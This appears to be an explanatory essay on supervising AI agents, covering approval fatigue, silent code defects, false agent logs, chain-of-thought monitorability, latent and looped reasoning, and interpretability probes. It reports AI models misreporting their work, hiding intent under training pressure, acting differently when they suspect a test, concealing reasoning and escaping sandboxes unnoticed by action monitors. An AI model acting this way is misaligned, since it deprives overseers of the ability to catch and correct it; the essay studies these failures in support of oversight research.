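People seem to pay attention to some requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users may reject a plan because they would prefer another one, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with an occasional question about the whole task than with a constant stream of small ones.

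The automated check doesn't remove the need for a human supervisor, either. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user then has to make decisions in the sessions where the agent has had the most trouble, perhaps after hours with nothing to decide, much like the arrangement Bainbridge criticised. Her question about who notices a broken alarm also applies. Anthropic had an outside company, Apollo Research, attack the check with invented misbehaviour. The check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after improvements. These attacks were harder to catch than misbehaviour in ordinary traffic, so the miss rate in everyday use may be quite different. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

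### Defects that pass the tests

The testers had to notice something visibly dangerous, but a supervisor often has to find a *silent defect*, an error that triggers no warning and leaves the result looking correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills, who each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two and contained a silent defect in two. The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

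Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so asking supervisors whether they are sure would reveal very little about whether they had missed something.

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and refunds, and its code ignored the refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. From a step-by-step reconstruction by Dissanayake and colleagues, it is possible to work out what happened in the 43 failures:

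- in 6, participants relied on the automatic checks alone;
- in 23, they did only general checking, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code;
- in 5, they tested for a specific problem, but not the one that was there;
- in 5, they produced evidence of the defect and did not recognise it;
- in 4, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

Most of these people did more than click "approve" without reading, but they did not work out what could be wrong and then look for it. Participants who caught a defect spent almost twice as long on the task as those who did not, 10.8 minutes against 5.8.

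The model's opacity was not the obstacle here either. Participants could discover that the agent had ignored refunds without knowing why, because its output was a single short function that they could read, run and test as often as they liked. But code can itself be opaque to someone who does not program well. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the trend is plausible. It is worrying because coding agents let people produce programs that they could not have written and may be unable to check. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects participants fixed.

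Visible failures may make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since those 11 tasks came from only six people and some defects were much harder to find than others (participants fixed the easiest 75% of the time and the hardest 8%). Across all tasks, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

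Feedback seems to have helped more. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%, although they checked no more often, and more of their tests covered what the task required. Some of this improvement may come from practice. But supervisors in ordinary jobs often never learn which errors they missed.

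### When the agent's own record is wrong

Many agents produce a *trace*, a step-by-step record of what they did and why, which is supposed to make their work less opaque. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested in three studies how much traces help, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser.

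In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. The most common error was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. This happened six times, and only three of those participants noticed. In one attempt at another task, ordering a pizza, the agent logged that it had put three items in the cart when the cart contained two. The participant read the log and believed it.

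This participant had checked the log, but the log was false. Reading it more carefully would not have revealed the missing item, because the participant had to look at the cart itself. This case is closer to a problem of opacity than the dangerous command was, since the participant was relying on the system's own account of how it had reached its result.

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the displays. The participants' reasons are more informative. Several accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and one wrote that they might have followed a similar process themselves. An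 agent can carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, and a summary of the plan will not show the mistake.

The third study tested a new display combining the most useful features of the earlier ones. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so faster, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. The researchers do not consider this a meaningful improvement, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a modest benefit. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident than with the old display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Green ticks may have contributed to this, because the display put one beside every requirement that the agent's trace described as complete, even if the trace was mistaken.

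One participant in that study could check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Traces generally have this weakness, because a list of the websites an agent visited does not include any better ones it never found.

### Right answers by the wrong method

Even a perfect check of an agent's output can miss a faulty method. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Its final figures were within the permitted margin, so it would have passed. But when the scientists reviewed the run, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move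 at close to the average speed, and the same method would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly.

Opacity mattered in this case because the error lay in how the agent got from the data to the result, and nobody could have found it by comparing the result with the right answer. But the agent was opaque only to someone who saw just the output. Scientists who had the records of the run and knew how the analysis should go could find the mistake without knowing anything about the language model's internal numbers.

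The same laboratory looks for quick ways to check an analysis. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show two waves moving in opposite directions. A biologist can see almost immediately if it doesn't. Passi and Singh also describe an error that this check could miss. Python starts counting at zero, while MATLAB, another language that many scientists use, starts at one. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label shifts by one video frame, and the plot still looks plausible.

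Reading the full record is slow. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person roughly half an hour to read. Someone with a list of birthplaces and a map could probably answer the question sooner.

People take shortcuts when they supervise AI agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 software developers, most of them very experienced, in the summer of 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Many put effort into the instructions and the plan beforehand, then reviewed the result. When reviewing, some treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Some took passing tests as proof that the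 code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summaries for anything odd. Others trusted the agent most in areas they knew least about. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to them a month before, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems right, since nobody can read everything. But the experiments suggest that at least two of the shortcuts are risky. Every silent defect in the Python study passed the automatic checks, and participants who judged Magentic-UI by its process often accepted wrong answers. The interviews cannot measure how many errors the developers missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks. Skipping live monitoring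 is probably less safe with agents that run for hours.

### How good supervision can hide a bad system

When supervisors catch most of a system's errors, their corrections can make it look more reliable than it is. In the earlier example, the system errs 1% of the time and supervisors catch 90% of its errors, so only 0.1% of the finished work is wrong. A manager who sees only the finished work may conclude that the system is reliable enough to work alone. If the supervisors then leave, the error rate in the finished work rises tenfold, to 1%.

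In general, removing supervisors who catch a share d of the errors multiplies the failures by

1 / (1 − d)

If supervisors catch half of a system's errors, removing them doubles the failures, and if they catch 99%, failures rise a hundredfold. The better the supervisors are, the more misleading the record of finished work is about how the system would perform alone, because people have compensated for the machine's faults. Bainbridge described the reverse in industrial plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control, much as Norman's autopilot did with the fuel leak.

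Poor supervision hides far fewer of a system's errors. If people catch only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with the dangerous commands, removing those people raises the number of failures by about 16%. That is a reasonable argument for replacing them with something better. But an organisation has to know whether its supervision is good or poor, and it can't learn this from the finished work. An error rate of 0.1% could come from a poor agent with excellent supervisors, or from a good agent whose supervisors catch nothing.

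Counting corrections would help, but many go unrecorded. A developer may rewrite a line without reporting it, or stop an agent that has misunderstood and start again with a clearer request. Defects that nobody has found are also missing from the record. Opacity makes this worse, because engineers who understood how the agent worked might be able to estimate its weaknesses in another way. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES, 2025) points out that people often have to use their own knowledge to make up for an AI system's biases, although the opacity of machine learning tends to hide those biases even from the developers.

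### What an approval proves

Even a log with thousands of approvals is weak evidence that the actions were safe if supervisors rarely reject unsafe ones. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. If supervisors approve all the safe commands and, like Anthropic's testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones, their review only reduces the share of dangerous commands from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,157 among those approved.

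Records of activity are not much better. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants did some checking beyond what the experiment required, so a log of their actions would have made them look diligent. Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked eye movements and heart activity, and found no reliable sign of whether someone was about to miss a defect. If anything, typing was a bad sign, since participants who fixed the defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

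Mitchell and colleagues worry that developers may also use approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired people approve whatever sounds fluent, training will favour agents that write confident, simplified summaries, and such agents are harder to supervise well. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened. They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", causing fatigue in the short run and loss of skill in the long run. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% fits the claim about fatigue, but the improvement in the second round of the Python study shows that supervisors do not always get worse. There is still little evidence that supervising agents erodes people's skills over months or years.

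When something goes wrong, the approval log contains the name of the person who approved the action. Passi and Singh warn that supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", a term they take from Madeleine Clare Elish (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision, the supervisor takes the blame for a failure that other people's decisions largely shaped. Passi and Singh note that OpenAI introduced its ChatGPT agent with the assurance that "you're always in control", which casts the user as the responsible party.

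Suppose an employee approves a command that deletes a customer database, after approving 50 harmless ones the same morning. About 95% of the testers made the same mistake at that stage of a session, so blaming the employee would be somewhat unfair. An investigation could still easily put the deletion down to human error, and the company might discipline the employee and keep the approval system as it was, which would leave the next employee just as likely to make the same mistake. It would be fairer to blame a supervisor who had enough time, clear information and the authority to stop the agent, but didn't bother to look.

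### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, some for agent developers and some for the organisations that use agents. Several are meant to save the supervisor's attention for decisions that need it. The agent can do harmless things without asking, software can check whatever requires no judgement, and the agent can present related actions together. Breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts have the same purpose. The decline in vigilance during long sessions is a good reason to try them, although Anthropic's experiment did not test whether a break restores it.

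Other remedies deliberately slow the supervisor down. A supervisor might have to write down their own recommendation before seeing the agent's. They might also have to state what assumption an approval depends on before approving something important. This could have helped in the 23 tasks where participants in the Python study did only general checking, since it would have made them name something specific that could be wrong. But these steps take time, which people use agents to save, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

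An organisation can also plant known errors in the agent's work and count how many its supervisors catch. This helps with misleading records. If supervisors catch nine out of ten planted errors, and also correct nine real errors per 1,000 actions, the agent's real error rate is probably about ten per 1,000, or 1%, even if the error rate in the finished work is only 0.1%. Managers can also use missed planted errors to identify supervisors who need a break or more training.

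Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, since operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer only added to their work. Planting only a few errors and telling the supervisor about them afterwards might avoid this, and would also provide feedback that most supervisors lack. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring supervisors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results for other purposes.

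A supervisor whose bonus depends on how much work the agent completes has a reason not to stop it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want supervisors to be people who do not benefit from approval, and they want organisations to drop targets that reward volume. They also want supervisors to practise the underlying work regularly without AI. Passi and Singh add that supervisors need the time and authority to halt an agent or demand a new run, and that organisations should secure access to the relevant logs before adopting a system.

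One objection is that people will get used to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while they are under way. The Python study gives this reply some support, since participants who often used agents were no better at catching silent defects. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but point out that tired people do not read them closely, and that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust.

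Most of these remedies deal with inattention. A well-rested supervisor with no production targets could still read a log that lists three items and not know that the cart contains two. Such errors are easier to catch by comparing the agent's summaries with records it did not write, as Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, or by checking the data, as the biologists did, for something that must be true if the analysis is right. Planted errors are less useful because people can plant only the errors they think of. A supervisor who catches nine out of ten planted errors may catch far fewer of those an opaque system makes for reasons nobody has guessed.

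## How much can anyone see of what a current AI model is doing?

A supervisor who doesn't want to rely on an agent's own summary can inspect its actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes. They can also read its chain of thought. With access to the model itself, they can examine its internal activity, which is the numbers the network computes to produce each word. Agents produce far too much of this for people to read, so developers commonly have a second AI model check it and block anything suspicious.

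The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. An opaque system can still be monitorable to some degree. For example, a monitor may recognise that an agent is deleting backups even if nobody knows how the network produced that command.

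A monitor has to catch bad behaviour without raising the alarm at everything else. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, therefore multiplies two rates:

score = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of harmless cases left alone)

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. One that flags 90% of the bad cases and leaves 95% of the harmless ones alone scores 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

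### Actions

An agent can cause harm only through its actions, and ordinary software can record those actions without relying on the agent's own log. That log can be false, as it was in the pizza order.

An AI agent's actions often reveal little about its purpose. If an agent copies a customer list to another folder, it could be making a backup or preparing to send the list to somebody, and the command is the same either way. A monitor that sees only commands may have to wait for the next one to tell the difference, and that command could do the damage. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that monitoring chains of thought "can be far more effective" than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

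In one experiment, AISI had models try to escape a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach and do. A monitor checked the models' actions but did not read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in the weakest simulated sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, reached 32%.

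The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try to escape, even though AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off. Unnoticed escapes therefore made up about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. So the experiment gives an idea of how much an action monitor can miss when simple steps are enough, but provides very little evidence of how often models would try to break out in ordinary use.

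### Why models write out their reasoning

Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of one. To choose the next token, a model turns the text so far into numbers and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) describes a model's "depth" as how far it can think in a single step, and notes that even the best current models can't solve a complex problem in one step. They have to write down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next step.

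A hypothetical model with 100 layers can do at most about 100 operations in a row before it must output a token. But each token is fed back into the first layer, so a chain of thought 1,000 tokens long allows up to about 100,000 operations in a row. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of finding two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. A model might try 5 and 5, write down that the product is 25, and then try 3 and 7.

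Experiments on small models suggest that a model needs written steps for some tasks and can do without them for others. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained versions of one small language model to answer either directly or after writing out their steps. On school-level arithmetic problems, the version that answered directly got 25.5% right, and the version that wrote out its steps got 61.9%. On common-sense questions, writing out steps made the results slightly worse (62.9% against 68.3%).

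This difference is central to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which more than forty researchers signed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. The paper gives two reasons why reading a model's reasoning may work. The first is *necessity*. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a result from a late layer can get back to an earlier one only through written tokens, so any long enough series of steps has to pass through the text. The second is *propensity*, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't have to.

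Written reasoning is a better protection when a model needs it to complete a task than when the model writes it out of habit, because a habit can change. If the most dangerous acts take a lot of planning, and that planning requires written steps, a model could not carry them out without writing something relevant. Korbak and colleagues think this is likely for many severe risks, but leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. An agent that already has permission to delete a database needs hardly any reasoning to delete it.

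Reading a model's chain of thought has exposed misbehaviour in practice. Models that cheated on a task or obeyed instructions planted in a web page often wrote that they were doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Korbak and colleagues add that a chain of thought can reveal when a model has recognised that it is being tested, which its actions alone might not show.

### What the text can leave out

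A chain of thought is not a complete record, even when it is useful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar et al., 2026) describes three ways in which reading it can fail. The text may omit information the monitor needs, it may present that information in a form that people and other models can't easily follow, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion even though the text is clear. A better monitor might help with the second and third failures, but not with the first, because the information isn't in the text.

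Researchers can check for some of this with little effort. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has an ordinary language model grade chains of thought for *legibility*, whether a reader can follow them, and *coverage*, whether they include the reasoning that the answer needs. High grades for both are reassuring, but the network may still have reached the answer through different reasoning from what the text shows. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that leading models can already do some reasoning that never appears in the text.

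A suspicious chain of thought is much stronger evidence of a problem than a harmless-looking one is of safety. Korbak and colleagues warn of a "false sense of safety" when a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, since the objectionable part could happen inside the network while the text looks harmless.

They call the opportunity fragile because it depends on how companies train models today. Reasoning models learn largely by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. If developers reward only the result, they put no direct pressure on the chain of thought to look good, which is why it may contain things that the final answer would not. But nothing rewards readability either, so with enough of this training the text might drift away from readable English.

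OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" in its written reasoning did not stop most of its misbehaviour and taught it to hide its intent. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that grading only the final output can also make the reasoning less informative. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start producing safe-looking reasoning as well.

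Developers can also grade the chain of thought by accident. OpenAI found that it had done this with some of its models, investigated, and concluded that it was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this conclusion. Its reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The accident suggests that keeping the chain of thought readable requires attention from engineers throughout training, in addition to a decision by managers to do so.

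Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well a model's chain of thought can be monitored, publish the results, and take them into account when they train and release models. They do not ask developers to preserve monitorability in every case. A developer might reasonably accept a small loss of it in exchange for a model that behaves much better. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on showing chains of thought to the public, because public embarrassment could push companies to train the text to look safe.

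### Is the view getting worse?

In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By 10 November, its researchers were less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability. *No-CoT capability* is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). An increase in this capability weakens the argument that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. *Controllability* is how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning text should contain, and an increase makes that text a less dependable record of the model's reasoning.

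No-CoT capability improved with some changes to a model's architecture and with better *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had further training. Researchers measure base models by *perplexity*, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call no-CoT capability and controllability imperfect measures, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

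The finding about base models is the more troubling of the two, because a company can avoid an unusual architecture, but lower perplexity is one of the main reasons it trains larger models. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the same connection and asks all leading developers to publish how their models' unwritten reasoning grows as perplexity improves.

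Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how much models can do without written reasoning. It tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and similar models could answer about half of the questions that typically take a person three minutes. The limit, measured in human time, had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

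AISI's results suggest a jump. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, as 凤凰网 reports. The previous best among the models it had tested was about 6 minutes. At one doubling a year, that increase would take nearly three years. Redwood's three minutes and AISI's 40 come from different tests, so they shouldn't be read as a trend, and the ability to solve long mathematics problems this way may not carry over to planning a break-in or a fraud. Even so, the increase within AISI's own test is hard to dismiss.

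AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

Models' awareness of being watched makes all these results harder to interpret. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how they behave in real use. However, researchers learned much of this by reading chains of thought, so these were still informative.

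*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report of 2 December, concludes that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The comparison is with the institute's May forecast, *Loss of Oversight*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI has reported a significant decline in monitorability for Astra.

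Monitoring still has some use. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own activity records, their reasoning remained transparent, and the outside evaluator METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning. AISI considers monitoring especially useful for misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. In May, Jordan Taylor, who worked on both AISI reports, said that in his personal view oversight was "Not great, not terrible". He thought people could usually catch AIs that deliberately did bad things, but warned that they might be playing "on easy-mode" compared with what was coming.

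### Looped and latent reasoning

Changes to a model's architecture can allow more computation between one written token and the next. A *looped transformer*, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs numbers through the same layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka describes a small Chinese model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs its 22 layers twice, so it has the depth of a 44-layer model but needs memory for only 22 layers of weights. Another looped model, ByteDance's Ouro, runs 48 layers four times.

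A looped model still writes tokens and can still produce a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens. *Latent reasoning* goes further. Normally, the network's final layer produces a list of numbers, the model uses the list to pick a token, and only the token goes back in. In latent reasoning, the list itself goes back in as the next input, and this repeats several times before the model returns to writing its answer. The intermediate steps are then numbers instead of words. Researchers sometimes call this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

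Latent reasoning appeals to developers because it is efficient, since a few lists of numbers can replace a long text. Ferreira and colleagues tested two latent-reasoning models, which leave no steps for anyone to read, on arithmetic problems. The models scored 55.5% and 56.1%, compared with 61.9% for written reasoning and 25.5% for direct answers, so they kept more than four-fifths of the benefit of written steps.

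In early September 2026, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had built Astra as a looped transformer. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, said that if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI has not confirmed the report. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its current leading models, "including Astra", is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra loops, and the company referred further questions to his statement. In December, draganover still described the design as "reportedly" looped.

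Pachocki's statement is still informative. If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, it must write down much of its reasoning on hard problems, which makes it very different from a model that reasons mostly in neuralese. Raschka thinks looping is likely, but points out that an ordinary transformer with twice as many layers would fit the statement equally well.

According to Raschka, OpenAI's *system card* for Astra (the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks) reports that the model's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it is shorter and less informative. Pachocki said that chain-of-thought monitoring was "unfortunately trending in a negative direction" for reasons that did not depend on architecture. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki signed the 2025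 paper asking developers to measure and report monitorability.

Raschka doubts that shorter reasoning is much of a concern, because better models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, just as a well-prepared student needs less scratch paper in an exam. He notes that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens for similar results, and that nobody considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. This is a good argument against blaming the loop, but it is less reassuring about supervision, because shorter reasoning gives supervisors less to read, whatever made it shorter.

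Outsiders can't settle the question of Astra's design by themselves because its weights are secret. OpenAI also hides most of Astra's chains of thought from users, as it has done with its models since its first reasoning model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes giving qualified third parties, such as governments and accredited researchers, access to a model's reasoning and the relevant details of its architecture. They could then check whether the model reasons by means other than text and whether it still needs the text for complex problems. The proposal excludes the public, partly because competitors could train their own models on the reasoning and partly because the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that isn't in the final answer.

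### Reading the internal activity

Anyone with the model's weights can record every number it computes. Finding out what the numbers mean is harder, and researchers have several tools for this.

A *probe* is the simplest. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a model is relying on a hint in the question instead of working out the answer:

1. The engineer collects many examples, and labels each according to whether the model relied on the hint.
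2. For each example, the engineer records the network's activity at some point, as a list of numbers h.
3. A training algorithm finds weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) comes out close to 1 for the examples where the model relied on the hint and close to 0 for the others. (This is the calculation of a single neuron, with w·h short for the weighted sum.)
4. On a new question, the probe turns the recorded activity into a score between 0 and 1.

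The probe is fast and takes little compute, but it can detect only what someone thought of in advance and could label. The pattern it detects may also be something that happened to accompany the behaviour in the examples, rather than the behaviour itself.

A *sparse autoencoder* does not need labels. It deals with the fact that a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, apparently because networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting them overlap. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the list h from a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on:

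h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training penalises both a poor copy of h and the use of many patterns at once, so for any given text nearly all the numbers f₁, f₂ … are zero. Researchers look at which texts activate a pattern, or *feature*, and guess what it stands for. One might be active for legal language, another for errors in code. They can test the guess by turning the feature up or down inside the model and checking whether the output changes as expected. The copy is never perfect, though, and this method does not reveal whatever is missing from the dictionary.

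Researchers use *circuit tracing* to try to follow how features affect one another. They replace parts of the network with a stand-in made of features, run it on a single prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and to the answer. They draw these contributions as arrows in a diagram and remove the weak ones. Then they suppress some of the features in the real model to check whether the diagram correctly predicts the effect.

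In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This is a clear case of a model's words differing from its computation, although the words were an explanation after the fact and not a chain of thought. The researchers got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

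Internal methods have also helped in audits. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed could only use the model from outside. But the successful teams could search the training data as well as read the network's activity, so their success doesn't show how much the internal methods contributed. In May 2026, Taylor thought people could usually find hidden goals that researchers had built into a model, using internal methods among others, at least if the model was aware of those goals.

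Anthropic used similar methods before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Its researchers found features connected with recognising a test, and when they suppressed some of these, the model misbehaved more in certain tests. This finding is useful for judging a model that looks well behaved in evaluations, and a supervisor who could see only the model's actions would have had trouble discovering it.

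These successes are narrow compared with what some researchers once hoped for, a more or less complete account of how a network works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. It now prefers to work on specific safety problems, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods first. Earlier that year, the team had reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which did worse than plain probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. Korbak and colleagues similarly thought that interpretability would need further breakthroughs to become a reliable tool for overseeing agents.

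### How much depends on written reasoning?

If a probe can detect something directly in the network's activity, losing the written reasoning might matter less. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by adding to each question a sentence in which the user suggested the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on the hint if the hint changed its answer to the one suggested. Because the hints were correct, a monitor could not identify these cases just by looking for wrong answers. The researchers first had to give the models extra training because some of them hardly used the hints.

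Probes that read the network's activity while it produced the answer performed most consistently, whether the model had reasoned in words, in latent form or not at all. Monitors that read written reasoning could match the probes on arithmetic, where a model that had copied the hint often wrote steps that didn't lead to its answer. On common-sense questions, many different lines of reasoning can support the same answer, so monitors could learn less from the text. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that in their experiment monitorability depended more on the task and on how much access the monitor had to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was in words.

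This is evidence that supervision can still work when a model doesn't write out its reasoning. But the models had about a billion weights and were doing short problems, and the probes had learned from examples labelled for the exact behaviour in question. A supervisor of a large agent seldom knows in advance what to label. When the researchers switched to a different set of questions, monitoring still worked fairly well for arithmetic but got worse for common sense. The experiment shows that the information was still in the network, but not that anyone could find it without knowing what to look for. Someone reading a chain of thought, by contrast, may notice a problem that nobody had thought of.

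Anwar and colleagues question whether the decline in chain-of-thought monitorability is inevitable. They trained models to write reasoning that helps a monitor predict their behaviour, and monitorability improved in several settings, whether or not it had deteriorated in those models before. The reasoning also became more faithful to how the models reached their answers. This is encouraging, given how badly the attempt to penalise "bad thoughts" went. The new training may have worked better because it rewards informative reasoning, whereas the penalty rewards reasoning that looks innocent.

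Such training presumably makes a model more likely to explain itself but can't restore its need to do so, because a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning will still be able to. Anwar and colleagues say further work must establish whether the gains survive more training and attempts at evasion, particularly as models get better at reasoning without writing. OpenAI's and AISI's findings make those questions fairly urgent.

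Only people who control a model or have its weights can use probes or train it for monitorability. A hospital that rents a commercial model can record the agent's actions and read whatever summary of its reasoning the developer provides, but it can't attach a probe or retrain the model to make its reasoning easier to follow. The model may become more opaque to the hospital while its developer gets better at reading it.

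## Did opacity contribute to harm in real incidents?

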